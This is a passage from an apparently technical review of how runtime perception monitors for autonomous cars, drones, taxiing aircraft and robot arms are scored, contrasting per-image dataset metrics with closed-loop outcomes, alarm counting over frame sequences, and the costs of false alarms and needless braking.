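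Guerin and colleagues ran this scene 53 times for 220 time steps each, corrupting the camera images in twelve ways, including rain, sun flare, shifted pixels and noise. They scored the same monitor in two ways. First, they judged each image alone and counted any missed or falsely detected object as a detector error. Second, they used what happened in the simulation, with a mission reward of 1 for each step in which the car moved and a safety reward of −1 for each step in collision.

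| Scoring | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor scored well on the dataset. The detector was wrong on 24.7% of images, the monitor caught three quarters of those errors, and its false alarms affected only 6.5% of images. In the loop, the monitor prevented half of the accidents but eliminated 80% of the driving, or 176 of the 220 steps.

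The Availability Cost rose so much because, in the second scoring, a stop ends the episode and the car earns no mission reward for any later step. One false alarm early in the run therefore raises the Availability Cost as much as two hundred would. Correct alarms also raise it, even if the detector's error was harmless, whereas in the first scoring they added nothing.

The same image scores can lead to different amounts of lost driving, depending on how the alarms are spread across the runs. The monitor raised an alarm on about 25% of images. If those images had all belonged to the same quarter of the runs, the car would have lost about a quarter of its driving. If they had been scattered at random over all runs, a typical run would have ended at the fourth step, and the car would have lost about 98% of its driving.

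Safety Gain fell because the second scoring counts only the errors after which the car hits someone, and the monitor was worse at catching those.

Two simplifications affect the result in opposite directions. The simulated car stopped from one step to the next, which inflates the Safety Gain because alarms that would have come too late for real brakes still prevented accidents. The simulated car also stayed stopped for the rest of the run, whereas a real car could drive on after a false alarm. If each stop lasted 20 steps instead, a single false alarm would take up at most 9% of the episode. The 80% loss therefore applies only to this monitor combined with this fallback. It also doesn't predict the loss in ordinary traffic, since a pedestrian stepped out in every run and the experiment used deliberately corrupted images.

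The monitor did poorly even by the experiment's own rules. Without it, 8 of the 53 runs (about 15%) would have ended in an accident, and it prevented 4 of those. Stopping the car at the first step in four out of five runs, chosen at random, would have prevented about six of the eight on average and lost no more driving than the monitor did. Eight accidents are too few to show that the monitor was worse than chance, but they don't suggest that it was better.

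### When rejecting a good option is dangerous

Guerin and colleagues also scored a monitor for drones that have lost their position over a city and must land. A network labels each part of the camera image with a class such as road, building, tree or low vegetation. The drone lists circular landing zones that seem free of roads and buildings, then picks the least hazardous one. The monitor rechecks each candidate at full resolution and rejects it if any forbidden pixel appears. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

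The test used 70 aerial images, each in its original form and with five kinds of corruption, for a total of 420. Availability does not matter in an emergency landing, so the study reports only the two safety measures.

| Scoring | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate zone judged alone | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| The place where the drone lands | 0.108 | 0.212 |

The figures in the first row add up to 1, so they are equivalent to recall and miss rate. The monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe zones. The figures in the second row add up to 0.320, which is how far the unmonitored drone's choices fell short of the best ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor made up only a third of that shortfall.

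False alarms explain the difference. Suppose the drone is hovering above a road and the camera shows one suitable meadow. If the monitor wrongly rejects the meadow, the parachute opens over the road. The first scoring does not count this danger, because an alarm on a safe zone leaves the safety return at 1. Under the second scoring, the safety return falls to 0 and the Safety Gain for that image is negative. The fallback term in the first section's bound on harm covers this danger.

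### Running the same drive with and without the monitor

In a simulator, the evaluator can run a drive with the monitor disconnected from the brakes, reset the world to the same initial state, and run the drive again with the monitor connected. Neither a real street nor a recording allows this. Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes. The following numbers for 1,000 pairs are invented.

| | Harm with monitor | No harm with monitor |
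|---|---|---|
| Harm without monitor | 8 | 22 |
| No harm without monitor | 4 | 966 |

The monitor prevented harm in 22 drives and caused it in 4. If each case of harm counts as 1 and perfect perception would have avoided all of them, Safety Gain is (22 − 4) / 1,000 = 0.018 and Residual Hazard is (8 + 4) / 1,000 = 0.012. From two separate batches of drives, engineers would learn only that harm fell from 30 cases to 12, and would not know to investigate the four accidents the monitor caused.

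Paired runs can also show whether an alarm was needed. Sinha and colleagues found that over 80% of the runs in which their monitor braked a simulated taxiing aircraft to a stop would have ended in failure without the intervention. Their monitor almost never triggered without a perception fault, even with a risk tolerance of only 5%. The remaining stops, under a fifth of the total, were therefore not needed to keep the aircraft on the runway, though most of them correctly warned of bad estimates.

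For a fair comparison, the two runs may differ only in the monitor's effect. They need the same starting positions, speeds, traffic and weather, and the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its random events. The same seed may not be enough if all road users draw from one stream of random numbers, because a car that brakes can change the order of the draws, and a cyclist far away may then turn left instead of right. Giving each road user a separate stream prevents this. Running the drive twice with the monitor disconnected is a simple check, since any difference between those runs is noise. If the simulator cannot reproduce a run exactly, the evaluator has to repeat each starting state with many seeds and compare averages.

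The two runs are supposed to diverge after the alarm. When the car brakes, the driver behind it has to react, and the result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of that driver.

### Taxiing aircraft

Engineers tested monitors in closed loop before Safety Gain was defined. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated a system for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists two goals for that system: to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and to minimise unnecessary stops.

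Three of the system's monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line without the neural network, using GPS, conventional image processing or inertial sensors. The system uses whichever estimate it rates most reliable. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and helps the aircraft to resume after a temporary intervention. The system can command the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft does not always have to stop when there is doubt.

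To provoke failures, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. For example, they trained it only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. In the runs that Cofer shows, the monitors intervene and keep the aircraft safe. These before-and-after runs demonstrate that the chain from alarm to brakes works, but they use a network chosen to fail and don't measure how often the monitors miss a failure or stop the aircraft needlessly.

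*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) measures the effect of a similar fallback, in which a simulated aircraft reduces its speed each time a monitor detects a likely failure, until it sees a safe image again. The paper calculates that the aircraft would leave the runway from 25.75% of starting states without the monitor and 14.83% with it, which it reports as 42% fewer failures. The 42% figure treats every starting state as equally likely, whereas a real aircraft usually starts near the centre line.

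The monitor missed failures on a runway with yellow lines, which no runway in its training data had. It also slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles per second. A dataset score would not reflect this slowdown, because stored images stay the same however long the monitor takes to process them.

### From a table of errors to a closed loop

Simulating thousands of drives takes a lot of computation, but part of the answer can be calculated instead. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed for following the centre line. They divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three: straight, left and right. A confusion matrix records how often the network gives each estimate for each true state. Of 7,035 images taken while the aircraft was heading straight, the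 network classified 4,748 correctly (67.5%), 2,139 as heading left (30.4%) and 148 as heading right (2.1%).

At each step, the model draws an estimate using these shares as the probabilities for the true state, looks up the controller's command and moves the aircraft to its next state. This makes it a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Standard software can then compute how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway (stray more than 8 metres from the centre line) or turn by more than 35 degrees.

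Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a monitor that recognises patterns of activity inside the network that had accompanied large errors. If the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row the system aborts. The monitor accepted 9,125 of 11,108 images, or 82.1%. The network's accuracy for heading was 76% on the accepted images and 70% on all images.

That improvement has a larger effect in the loop than its size suggests. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The published probabilities give a 26.6% chance that wrong estimates make the controller turn right, which leaves the aircraft right of the centre line and heading right. A second right turn, which has a 3.7% chance, makes the aircraft exceed 35 degrees. The monitor lowers the two probabilities to 23.7% and 1.8%.

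- Without the monitor: 0.266 × 0.037 = 0.98%
- With the monitor: 0.237 × 0.018 = 0.43%

The monitor more than halves the risk of turning too far within two steps. Most of this reduction comes from rejecting errors in the second state, which is rare in the dataset but is where the first error takes the aircraft. The corresponding error to the left is far less dangerous because the network almost never mistakes a left heading for a right one. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it combines the two directions.

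The calculation relies on the strong assumption, stated by Păsăreanu and colleagues, that the images are independent samples from a distribution that does not change. Under that assumption, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million per step, and the system almost never aborts. But ten images taken within half a second show nearly the same scene, so if low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the other nine. In the extreme case where the monitor always accepts all ten or rejects all ten, the chance of an abort is 17.9%, and the same dataset is compatible with both figures.

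In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues relaxed part of this assumption by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. They calculated the risk that an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight would stray too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps each.

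| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure assumes that the light on the taxiway may change at every step, which no aircraft will experience. It is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for darkness. Darkness is also worse in the first period than in the second, probably because the aircraft then enters the second period already off course. Watson and colleagues analysed the aircraft without a monitor, but a monitor's error rates, averaged over all conditions, can likewise be wrong for every single drive.

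### Driving monitors in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from road driving. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) presents a supervisor for driving networks and compares it with six other kinds of runtime supervision. All of them supervised the same network, SparseDriveV2, which proposes many possible paths and scores each one. They were tested in CARLA on 160 routes with rare and difficult events, such as animals crossing the road or a construction site blocking the lane. Every method drove each route once, with the same random seed. Another 40 routes were used only to set thresholds.

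One of the six was an uncertainty monitor, a type that evaluators often test on recordings. It raises an alarm after three updates in a row in which the network's scores do not clearly favour one path. The car then slows down and, if the alarm persists, stops. The table includes two more of the alternatives. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. Success means finishing the route without a serious violation or timeout.

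| Supervision | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| Safe-distance rules | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| Adjusting speed along the planned path | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

With the uncertainty monitor, the driving score hardly changed, but the car succeeded on 74 routes instead of 102. All six alternatives lowered the success rate. The monitor could have caused 28 failures and prevented none, or caused 40 and prevented 12, and these cases would need different fixes. Each route was run only once, so chance also affects the counts, and the study's team built the alternatives itself.

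A second experiment, on 200 routes, shows where the successes go. It adds the parts of AutoAgent0 one at a time.

| Configuration | Collisions per route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| + rejecting unsafe paths | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| + correcting the list of nearby objects | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| + recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Rejecting unsafe paths prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions. Success still fell slightly because the car could only brake if no path was acceptable. If it stayed behind an obstacle until time ran out, it failed the route. Better information about nearby objects reduced both misses and needless interventions. The last step let the car respond to an alarm in other ways, such as reversing or passing the obstacle, which raised both successes and collisions. The path checks would get the same dataset score with either response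 to an alarm.

The study also used 34 of the routes to test different minimum scores for accepting a path. A higher minimum makes the check stricter.

| Minimum score | Paths rejected | Collisions per route | Routes that timed out | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 0.176 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.7% | 0.118 | 2 | 85.3% |
| 0.43 | 1.1% | 0.059 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 4.2% | 0.029 | 8 | 76.5% |
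| 0.84 | 8.6% | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

On a fixed dataset, a laxer check can never reject more paths than a stricter one. In this small closed-loop sample, the laxest check rejected more than twice as many as the one at 0.40. A plausible reason is that the car accepted poor paths early on and ended up in places where none of the paths it proposed were acceptable.

An alarm also has to make the car brake. Each of the six alternatives could replace the planned path only if its own proposal scored higher. In one run with animals on the road, the safe-distance rules called for braking, but the network's original path scored higher, so the car kept going and crashed. In another, the uncertainty monitor's warning did not last for the three updates needed to trigger braking, and the car hit a pedestrian.

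AutoAgent0's own results have a different timing problem. When the system needs a recovery manoeuvre, it queries a large vision-language model, and the simulator pauses until the answer arrives, a median of 4.18 seconds later. A car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres in that time, so *AutoAgent0* notes that its safety gains do not demonstrate protection during such a delay.

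## How should alarms be counted when frames come in sequences?

At ten frames a second, a car's camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, and evaluators often report a monitor's errors as a share of those frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a monitor that is wrong on one is often wrong on the next. As in the pedestrian test, the same share of errors can lead to very different numbers of stops, depending on how the alarms are spread. The number of collisions can also differ greatly, since a single alarm can save a pedestrian if it comes early enough.

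### The same share of frames, different outcomes

Suppose a monitor running at 10 frames per second raises a false alarm on 0.1% of frames, or 36 frames an hour. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a one-minute episode of 600 frames would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ = 45%. If instead the false alarms came in runs of 18 frames, perhaps because low sun dazzles the camera for 1.8 seconds at a time, the 36 frames would form only two events an hour.

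| False alarms | Independent frames | Runs of 18 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of 3-second windows with an alarm | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Share of one-minute episodes with an alarm | 45% | 3.4% |
| Events per hour | 36 | 2 |

Dependence between frames has the opposite effect on misses. Suppose a hazard is visible for 20 frames and the monitor detects it on 30% of frames. If the frames are independent, the monitor misses the hazard in every frame with probability 0.7²⁰ = 0.08%. If all 20 frames succeed or fail together, it misses 70% of hazards. Real sequences fall in between. For example, if the 20 frames behaved like four independent groups of five, the monitor would miss 0.7⁴ = 24% of hazards.

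An evaluator who treats frames as independent will therefore overestimate the number of false-alarm events and, more dangerously, underestimate the number of missed hazards.

### From alarm frames to events

To count events, the evaluator first has to decide when to treat several alarms as one. A score that fluctuates around the threshold can split a single episode of sunset glare into a dozen short alarms. One sensible rule is to merge alarms that occur while the fallback triggered by the first is still running. In the earlier example, the car takes about 2.5 seconds to brake to a standstill from 50 km/h, and further alarms during that time have no effect.

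Many evaluators cut a recording into windows of fixed length and give each window the highest score of any frame in it. One frame above the threshold then makes the whole window an alarm. Longer windows raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, even though the monitor has not changed.

The evaluator needs a deadline to count misses. Detection delay is the time from the start of the problem to the alarm, and lead time is the time from the alarm to the harm it should prevent. At 50 km/h, the car covers its stopping distance of 20.7 metres in 1.5 seconds, so an alarm with a lead time of less than 1.5 seconds counts as a miss.

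There should also be a limit on how early an alarm can come and still count as correct. Suppose a monitor raises two false alarms an hour at random times. If any alarm during a failed ten-minute drive counted, this monitor would detect 28% of failures by luck. If only alarms in a particular 3-second window counted, it would detect less than 0.3% of them by luck.

The last choice is whether to divide the number of alarms by hours, kilometres or missions. Two false alarms an hour equal one every 25 km at a steady 50 km/h, but one every 10 km in traffic averaging 20 km/h. Time spent waiting at red lights lowers the rate per hour without improving the monitor. If alarms occur at random at an average of two an hour, a 20-minute mission has a 49% chance of at least one interruption.

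### What a filter costs

Designers often suppress brief false alarms with a k-of-n filter, which triggers the fallback only if at least k of the last n frames are above the threshold. With a 3-of-5 filter and independent frames, the 36 false alarms an hour would fall to about one every 4,600 hours. If the false alarms come in runs of 18 frames, the filter removes none of them and only delays each one by two frames.

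That delay also applies to correct alarms. If every frame after the start of a hazard is above the threshold, a k-of-n filter adds k − 1 frames, which for 3-of-5 means 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. If the monitor detects the hazard on only some frames, the delay is much longer. In the next table, the hazard is again visible for 20 frames, but the car would hit the pedestrian two seconds after the first of them. The car can then stop in time only if the alarm comes within the first six frames.

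| Share of hazards missed | Independent frames | Fully dependent frames |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, any of the 20 frames counts | 0.08% | 70% |
| 3-of-5 filter, any of the 20 frames counts | 32% | 70% |
| No filter, alarm needed within 6 frames | 12% | 70% |
| 3-of-5 filter, alarm needed within 6 frames | 78% | 70% |

A stricter filter that requires three alarm frames in a row would miss 69% of hazards even without the deadline. Averaging the scores has a similar drawback because it delays the alarm. If a monitor averages its last ten scores and the score jumps from zero to twice the threshold, the average takes five frames to reach the threshold. If the score jumps to just above the threshold, the average takes all ten frames, and the car travels 14 metres in that time.

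Engineers can calculate error rates for more complicated alarm rules too. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) considers an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar. A monitor declares the vehicle lost if it loses the pipeline and does not find it again within a set time, between 5 and 30 seconds. After a false alarm, a ship's crew makes an unnecessary trip to collect the vehicle. If the monitor misses a real loss, the vehicle may surface somewhere dangerous, such as near a busy port.

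The engineers would have to lose the vehicle repeatedly to measure the miss rate directly. The method of Ruchkin and colleagues needs only labelled readings from the pipeline detector, which reports "visible", "not visible" or "unknown". It expresses the alarm rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, and breaks the probability of an error into smaller probabilities that can be estimated from the readings. In simulation, the estimates were about as accurate as those from recordings of the monitor, and more accurate when data were scarce. The estimates depend on correct assumptions about which readings are independent, as did the calculated probability that the taxiing aircraft would abort after ten rejections in a row.

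### SelfOracle: scoring windows before a crash

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) combines these choices in SelfOracle, a monitor for networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. SelfOracle contains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images from normal driving. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so SelfOracle uses the difference between an image and its reconstruction as the score.

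Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. They set the alarm threshold so that a chosen share ε of the distribution lies above it. In operation, SelfOracle compares an average of recent scores with this threshold, so a single odd frame is less likely to trigger an alarm.

They tested it in 72 simulations with three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions, including rain, fog, snow and changing daylight. A failure meant a collision or leaving the road. The simulator recorded 10 to 12 frames a second, and the scoring rules divide the frames around each failure as follows:

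- **The 50 frames before the failure** are a reaction period of 4 to 5 seconds. Alarms here earn no credit, because they leave too little time to react.
- **The 30 frames before that** form the anomalous window. An alarm here is correct, and silence is a miss.
- **Earlier blocks of 30 frames** are normal windows, in which any alarm is false. If several in a row contain alarms, only the first counts and the rest drop out of the analysis.
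- **The 60 frames after the failure** are a healing period, which does not count while the car returns to the road.

The deadline is strict. At the simulator's top speed of 30 miles per hour, the car covers up to about 60 metres in the reaction period, roughly three times the stopping distance of the car in the earlier example. An alarm three seconds before the crash would be useful to that car but does not count here. The rule better suits a system that hands over to a human driver. An alarm ten seconds before the crash is too early and counts as false, even if the same thickening fog caused both the alarm and the crash.

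These are the results for the variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions:

| | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False alarms in changed weather or light | 1,027 of 8,649 windows (12%) | 619 of 11,827 windows (5%) |
| False alarms in normal conditions | 4.6% of windows | 0.2% of windows |

The study's introduction reports the 77% detection rate alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the detailed results give a false-alarm rate of 4.6% at that detection rate.

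The number of normal windows differs between the two columns because the scoring drops repeated false alarms. Another version of SelfOracle, which raised no alarms at ε = 1%, has 16,242 normal windows, so the 7,593 windows missing from the ε = 5% column are presumably repeats. If so, the monitor was in alarm during 8,620 of 16,242 windows, or 53%, and an average false alarm lasted more than 20 seconds. The monitor raised roughly 75 to 90 separate false alarms per hour of driving in these conditions. All three figures (12%, 53% and the hourly rate) correctly describe the same monitor, but only the last two suggest how hard it would be to use on a rainy day.

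The rules also leave out some failures. The dataset contains 765 collisions and departures from the road, but only 526 have an anomalous window. The others presumably came too soon after the previous failure to leave room for one.

Stocco and Calzana regard the match between ε (5%) and the false-alarm rate in normal conditions (4.6%) as evidence that the gamma curve fits. But ε is a share of frames, while the false-alarm rate is a share of windows. If each frame independently had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, 79% of 30-frame windows would contain at least one such frame. The two figures can match only because scores change slowly, the monitor averages them and repeated alarms are left out of the count. They could differ with another window length or frame rate.

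Longer lead times barely reduced SelfOracle's scores, even when it had to predict a failure 6 seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because the simulated weather worsened gradually, giving warning signs well before each failure.

### MarMot: one outcome per recording

In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) use a monitor that alters each camera image and checks that the steering network responds consistently. For example, a mirrored image should produce the opposite steering angle. They average the inconsistency over ten frames and set the threshold 10% above the highest value seen in seven normal laps.

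Most of their tests use a small rover that follows a taped track. Each recording has a single outcome, so one or more alarms during a normal lap count as one false alarm, and any alarms during a recording that ends off the track count as one correct detection. In many of these recordings, the rover drives normally for 20 seconds before the engineers corrupt its images. Under the stated rule, an alarm in those first 20 seconds would also count as correct.

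The mirror test caught every failure caused by a badly trained steering network, but it caught only 35% of those caused by corrupted images on one track and 65% on the other. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that the time available to raise an alarm may explain the gap. The rover left the track after about 5 to 7 seconds with corrupted images, but after 20 to 40 seconds with badly trained networks. When they required alarms one or two seconds earlier, the scores for corrupted images dropped sharply, while those for badly trained networks hardly changed even when alarms had to come up to four seconds earlier.

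Percentages from the two studies are hard to compare because one counts laps and the other counts short windows. The mirror test raised false alarms on three normal laps of the second track, which Ayerdi and colleagues report as a rate of 10%. Together, the normal laps of that track took about 14 minutes, so this is about 13 false alarms an hour. SelfOracle's rate is lower, at 4.6%, but its windows last only 2.5 to 3 seconds, so it could raise as many as 66 false alarms an hour.

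Ayerdi and colleagues also tested SelfOracle's variational autoencoder under their own scoring rules. In simulated bad weather it caught all 65 failures, whereas it caught 77% in its original evaluation. The thresholds and recordings also differ, so the scoring rules may explain only part of the improvement. In these simulator tests, a failure counted only if the car had stayed on the road for at least 100 frames before it. The study gives the frame rate as 10 per second in one place and about 30 in another, so 100 frames could be 10 seconds or just over 3.

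### Giving more credit to earlier alarms

Researchers who monitor robot arms usually score whole task attempts. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that a monitor can get a high accuracy by waiting until the last moment, when the failure is obvious, or a perfect detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every attempt. They propose timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), which gives less credit to later alarms. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, write it as:

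TWA = ½ × [(1/F) Σ (1 − tᵢ/Tᵢ) + share of successful attempts without an alarm]

F is the number of failed attempts, and the sum covers those in which the monitor raised an alarm. The first alarm in attempt i comes at step tᵢ, and the attempt lasts Tᵢ steps. Balanced accuracy is the same average without the penalty for time.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
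| Raises an alarm at the start of every attempt | 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Catches every failure at the last step, no false alarms | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Catches every failure halfway through, no false alarms | 1.00 | 0.75 |

TWA alone therefore can't distinguish a useless monitor from an accurate one that is always late. Römer and colleagues' results include a similar case, on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. One monitor had a TWA of 0.54, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.55, and raised its alarms after 2% of the maximum duration. Another had almost the same TWA, 0.55, but its balanced accuracy was 0.71 and it raised its alarms after 32% of the maximum duration.

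In their experiments on real sequences, a monitor that judged each step alone raised false alarms in most successful attempts. Filtering the scores by adding them up over a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up the scores from the start of the attempt detected failures very late. This total recognised failures mainly because failed attempts last longer, so it is of little use to anyone who wants to intervene.

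An earlier alarm isn't always better either. In the failed attempts that Park and colleagues recorded with one robot model, OpenVLA, the failure began 40% of the way through on average. An alarm at that point gets a time credit of 0.60, whereas a random alarm after 5% of the attempt gets 0.95. Park and colleagues therefore also report the lag between each alarm and the start of the failure, which a language model identified from video. On unfamiliar tasks, their monitor raised its alarms an average of 2% of the attempt's length before the failure began, and an existing monitor raised them an average of 27% after it began. Very early and very late alarms can cancel out in these averages. The lags are also given as shares of an attempt, so a reader needs the attempt's length in seconds to tell whether a person could have stepped in.

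### Figures that make rates convertible

Readers can use a few raw counts to convert a monitor's rates into whatever unit they need. The table lists a minimum set of these counts, with invented values for the car.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Frame rate | 10 per second |
| Monitored time and distance | 100 hours, 3,000 km |
| Episodes | 300 drives of 20 minutes |
| Threshold and filter | 0.8, at least 3 of 5 frames |
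| False-alarm events, with the merging rule | 200, merged if less than 2.5 seconds apart |
| Total frames in false alarm | 3,600 |
| Drives with at least one false alarm | 110 |
| Hazards, with the number left out and why | 40, plus 3 too close to the previous one |
| Lead times that count as correct | 1.5 to 10 seconds |
| Hazards detected in time, too late, never | 28, 5, 7 |
| Lead times of correct alarms | median 2.4 seconds, shortest 1.5 |
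| Effect of an alarm during the test | none, the car drove on |

From these figures, a reader can calculate that false alarms took up 0.1% of frames, lasted 1.8 seconds on average and came twice an hour, or once every 15 km. At least one occurred in 37% of drives. If they had come at random times, that share would have been about 49%, so they must have clustered in certain drives, perhaps those into low sun. The monitor missed 12 of 40 hazards, or 30%. In five of those misses the alarm came too late, and a faster filter might have raised it in time. A list of the start and end times of every alarm and hazard would let readers apply other windows and deadlines.

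## What does a false alarm cost?

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does after each one, not only on how many occur per hour. Suppose the monitor in the car from the earlier examples raises two false alarms an hour at random times. The table compares four fallbacks, using invented durations.

| Fallback after each alarm | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drive at half speed for 10 seconds | 0.3% of driving time |
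| Stop, losing 30 seconds | 1.7% of driving time |
| Stop and wait 2 minutes for a remote operator | 6.7% of driving time |
| Abandon the drive | 49% of 20-minute drives |

Availability Cost, the lost mission reward from the pedestrian test, covers losses of this kind but leaves out the operator's time. If one operator looks after ten such cars, false alarms alone take up 40 minutes of every hour. When a car had a real problem, the operator would be busy two times out of three. With fifteen cars, the operator would have no free time, and the queue would keep growing.

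A stopped vehicle can also endanger others. In *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed cases in which Cruise robotaxis had become immobilised in traffic. None of the cases reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, but the agency added that the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stands and whether its hazard lights make it visible.

### Needless braking

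Hard braking puts the driver behind at risk. Suppose a second car follows the first at 50 km/h with a gap of one second, or 14 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 7 m/s² and the second then brakes equally hard, the second hits the first at about 35 km/h. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s² and the second brakes at 3 m/s², the gap never falls below 7 metres.

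NHTSA has investigated several vehicles for braking without cause. The table gives the totals from its files. Most of these totals count drivers' allegations that may relate to the problem.

| Vehicles | Reports or events | Crashes | Incidents with injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 3 |
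| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | 13 |
| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632 | 10 | 4 |
| Zoox robotaxis | not stated | 4 | 3 |

The Tesla figures come from NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which covers 695,000 cars. At highway speed, affected cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually cancelled the slowdown by pressing the accelerator, and none of the cars stopped completely. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but did not rule out a defect.

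The other cases mostly involve emergency braking or similarly hard stops. For the CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted the crashes and injuries, and Carrier Management (2024) gives the number of complaints and a population of about 3 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers about 295,000 vehicles across the other two Honda models. One of the Daimler reports NHTSA reviewed involved a death. In NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), all four collisions involved a vulnerable road user, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

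Dividing crashes by reports gives 1.6% for the CR-V and Accord and 6.9% for the Daimler trucks. Neither figure is the risk of a crash per false alarm, because drivers are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt, and many cases of needless braking probably go unreported.

The Cruise figure is closer to a real rate because it comes from the vehicles' own data. One hard braking in 763 contributed to a crash. However, NHTSA counted every braking above certain thresholds, appropriate or not. The example in the first section assumed that the fallback leads to harm after one alarm in 200. The Cruise data would match that rate if about 2,000 of the 7,632 brakings were needless and all ten crashes followed needless brakings.

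Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes the problem as rare and limited to cases where a vehicle or cyclist suddenly comes up close behind. Cruise found eight collisions that might be related. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

If the fallback is a warning to a driver, a false alarm takes almost no time, but it can make the driver less likely to respond to the next warning. In *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, Svenson, Grove and colleagues recorded 150 American trucks on their normal routes between 2013 and 2015. The trucks had radar systems from two brands that warned the driver and could brake automatically.

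The systems braked 264 times, and 9 of these were false. One brand accounted for 8 of the 9, though it braked only 30 times in total. FleetOwner's *NHTSA study collision avoidance systems can reduce crashes* (2016) reported that none of the activations the researchers examined was associated with a collision. The false brakings were much shorter on average than the others, according to Transport Topics' *Collision Avoidance Systems Succeed in NHTSA Field Test*.

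The warnings about stationary objects were far less reliable. In a sample of 454, 97% to 98% were false, depending on the brand. Bridges, overhead signs and guardrails on curves often triggered them. With one brand, a driver heard about 16 of these warnings in 70 hours of driving. They were about as urgent as the warning for an imminent collision with a moving vehicle, so a driver could easily mistake one for the other. Fleet managers worried about the effect on trust.

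Half of the trucks also had a camera that warned of lane departures, with a button that silenced it for 15 minutes. Svenson and colleagues saw signs that some drivers misused the button. One brand gave 14.5 lane warnings an hour, almost all of them for real lane crossings, but about two thirds of the crossings were intentional. Pressing the button would therefore suppress three or four warnings on average, about one of them for an unintentional crossing. A warning for an intentional crossing counts as correct if the event is a lane crossing, but the driver may still find it a nuisance.

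### The Tempe crash

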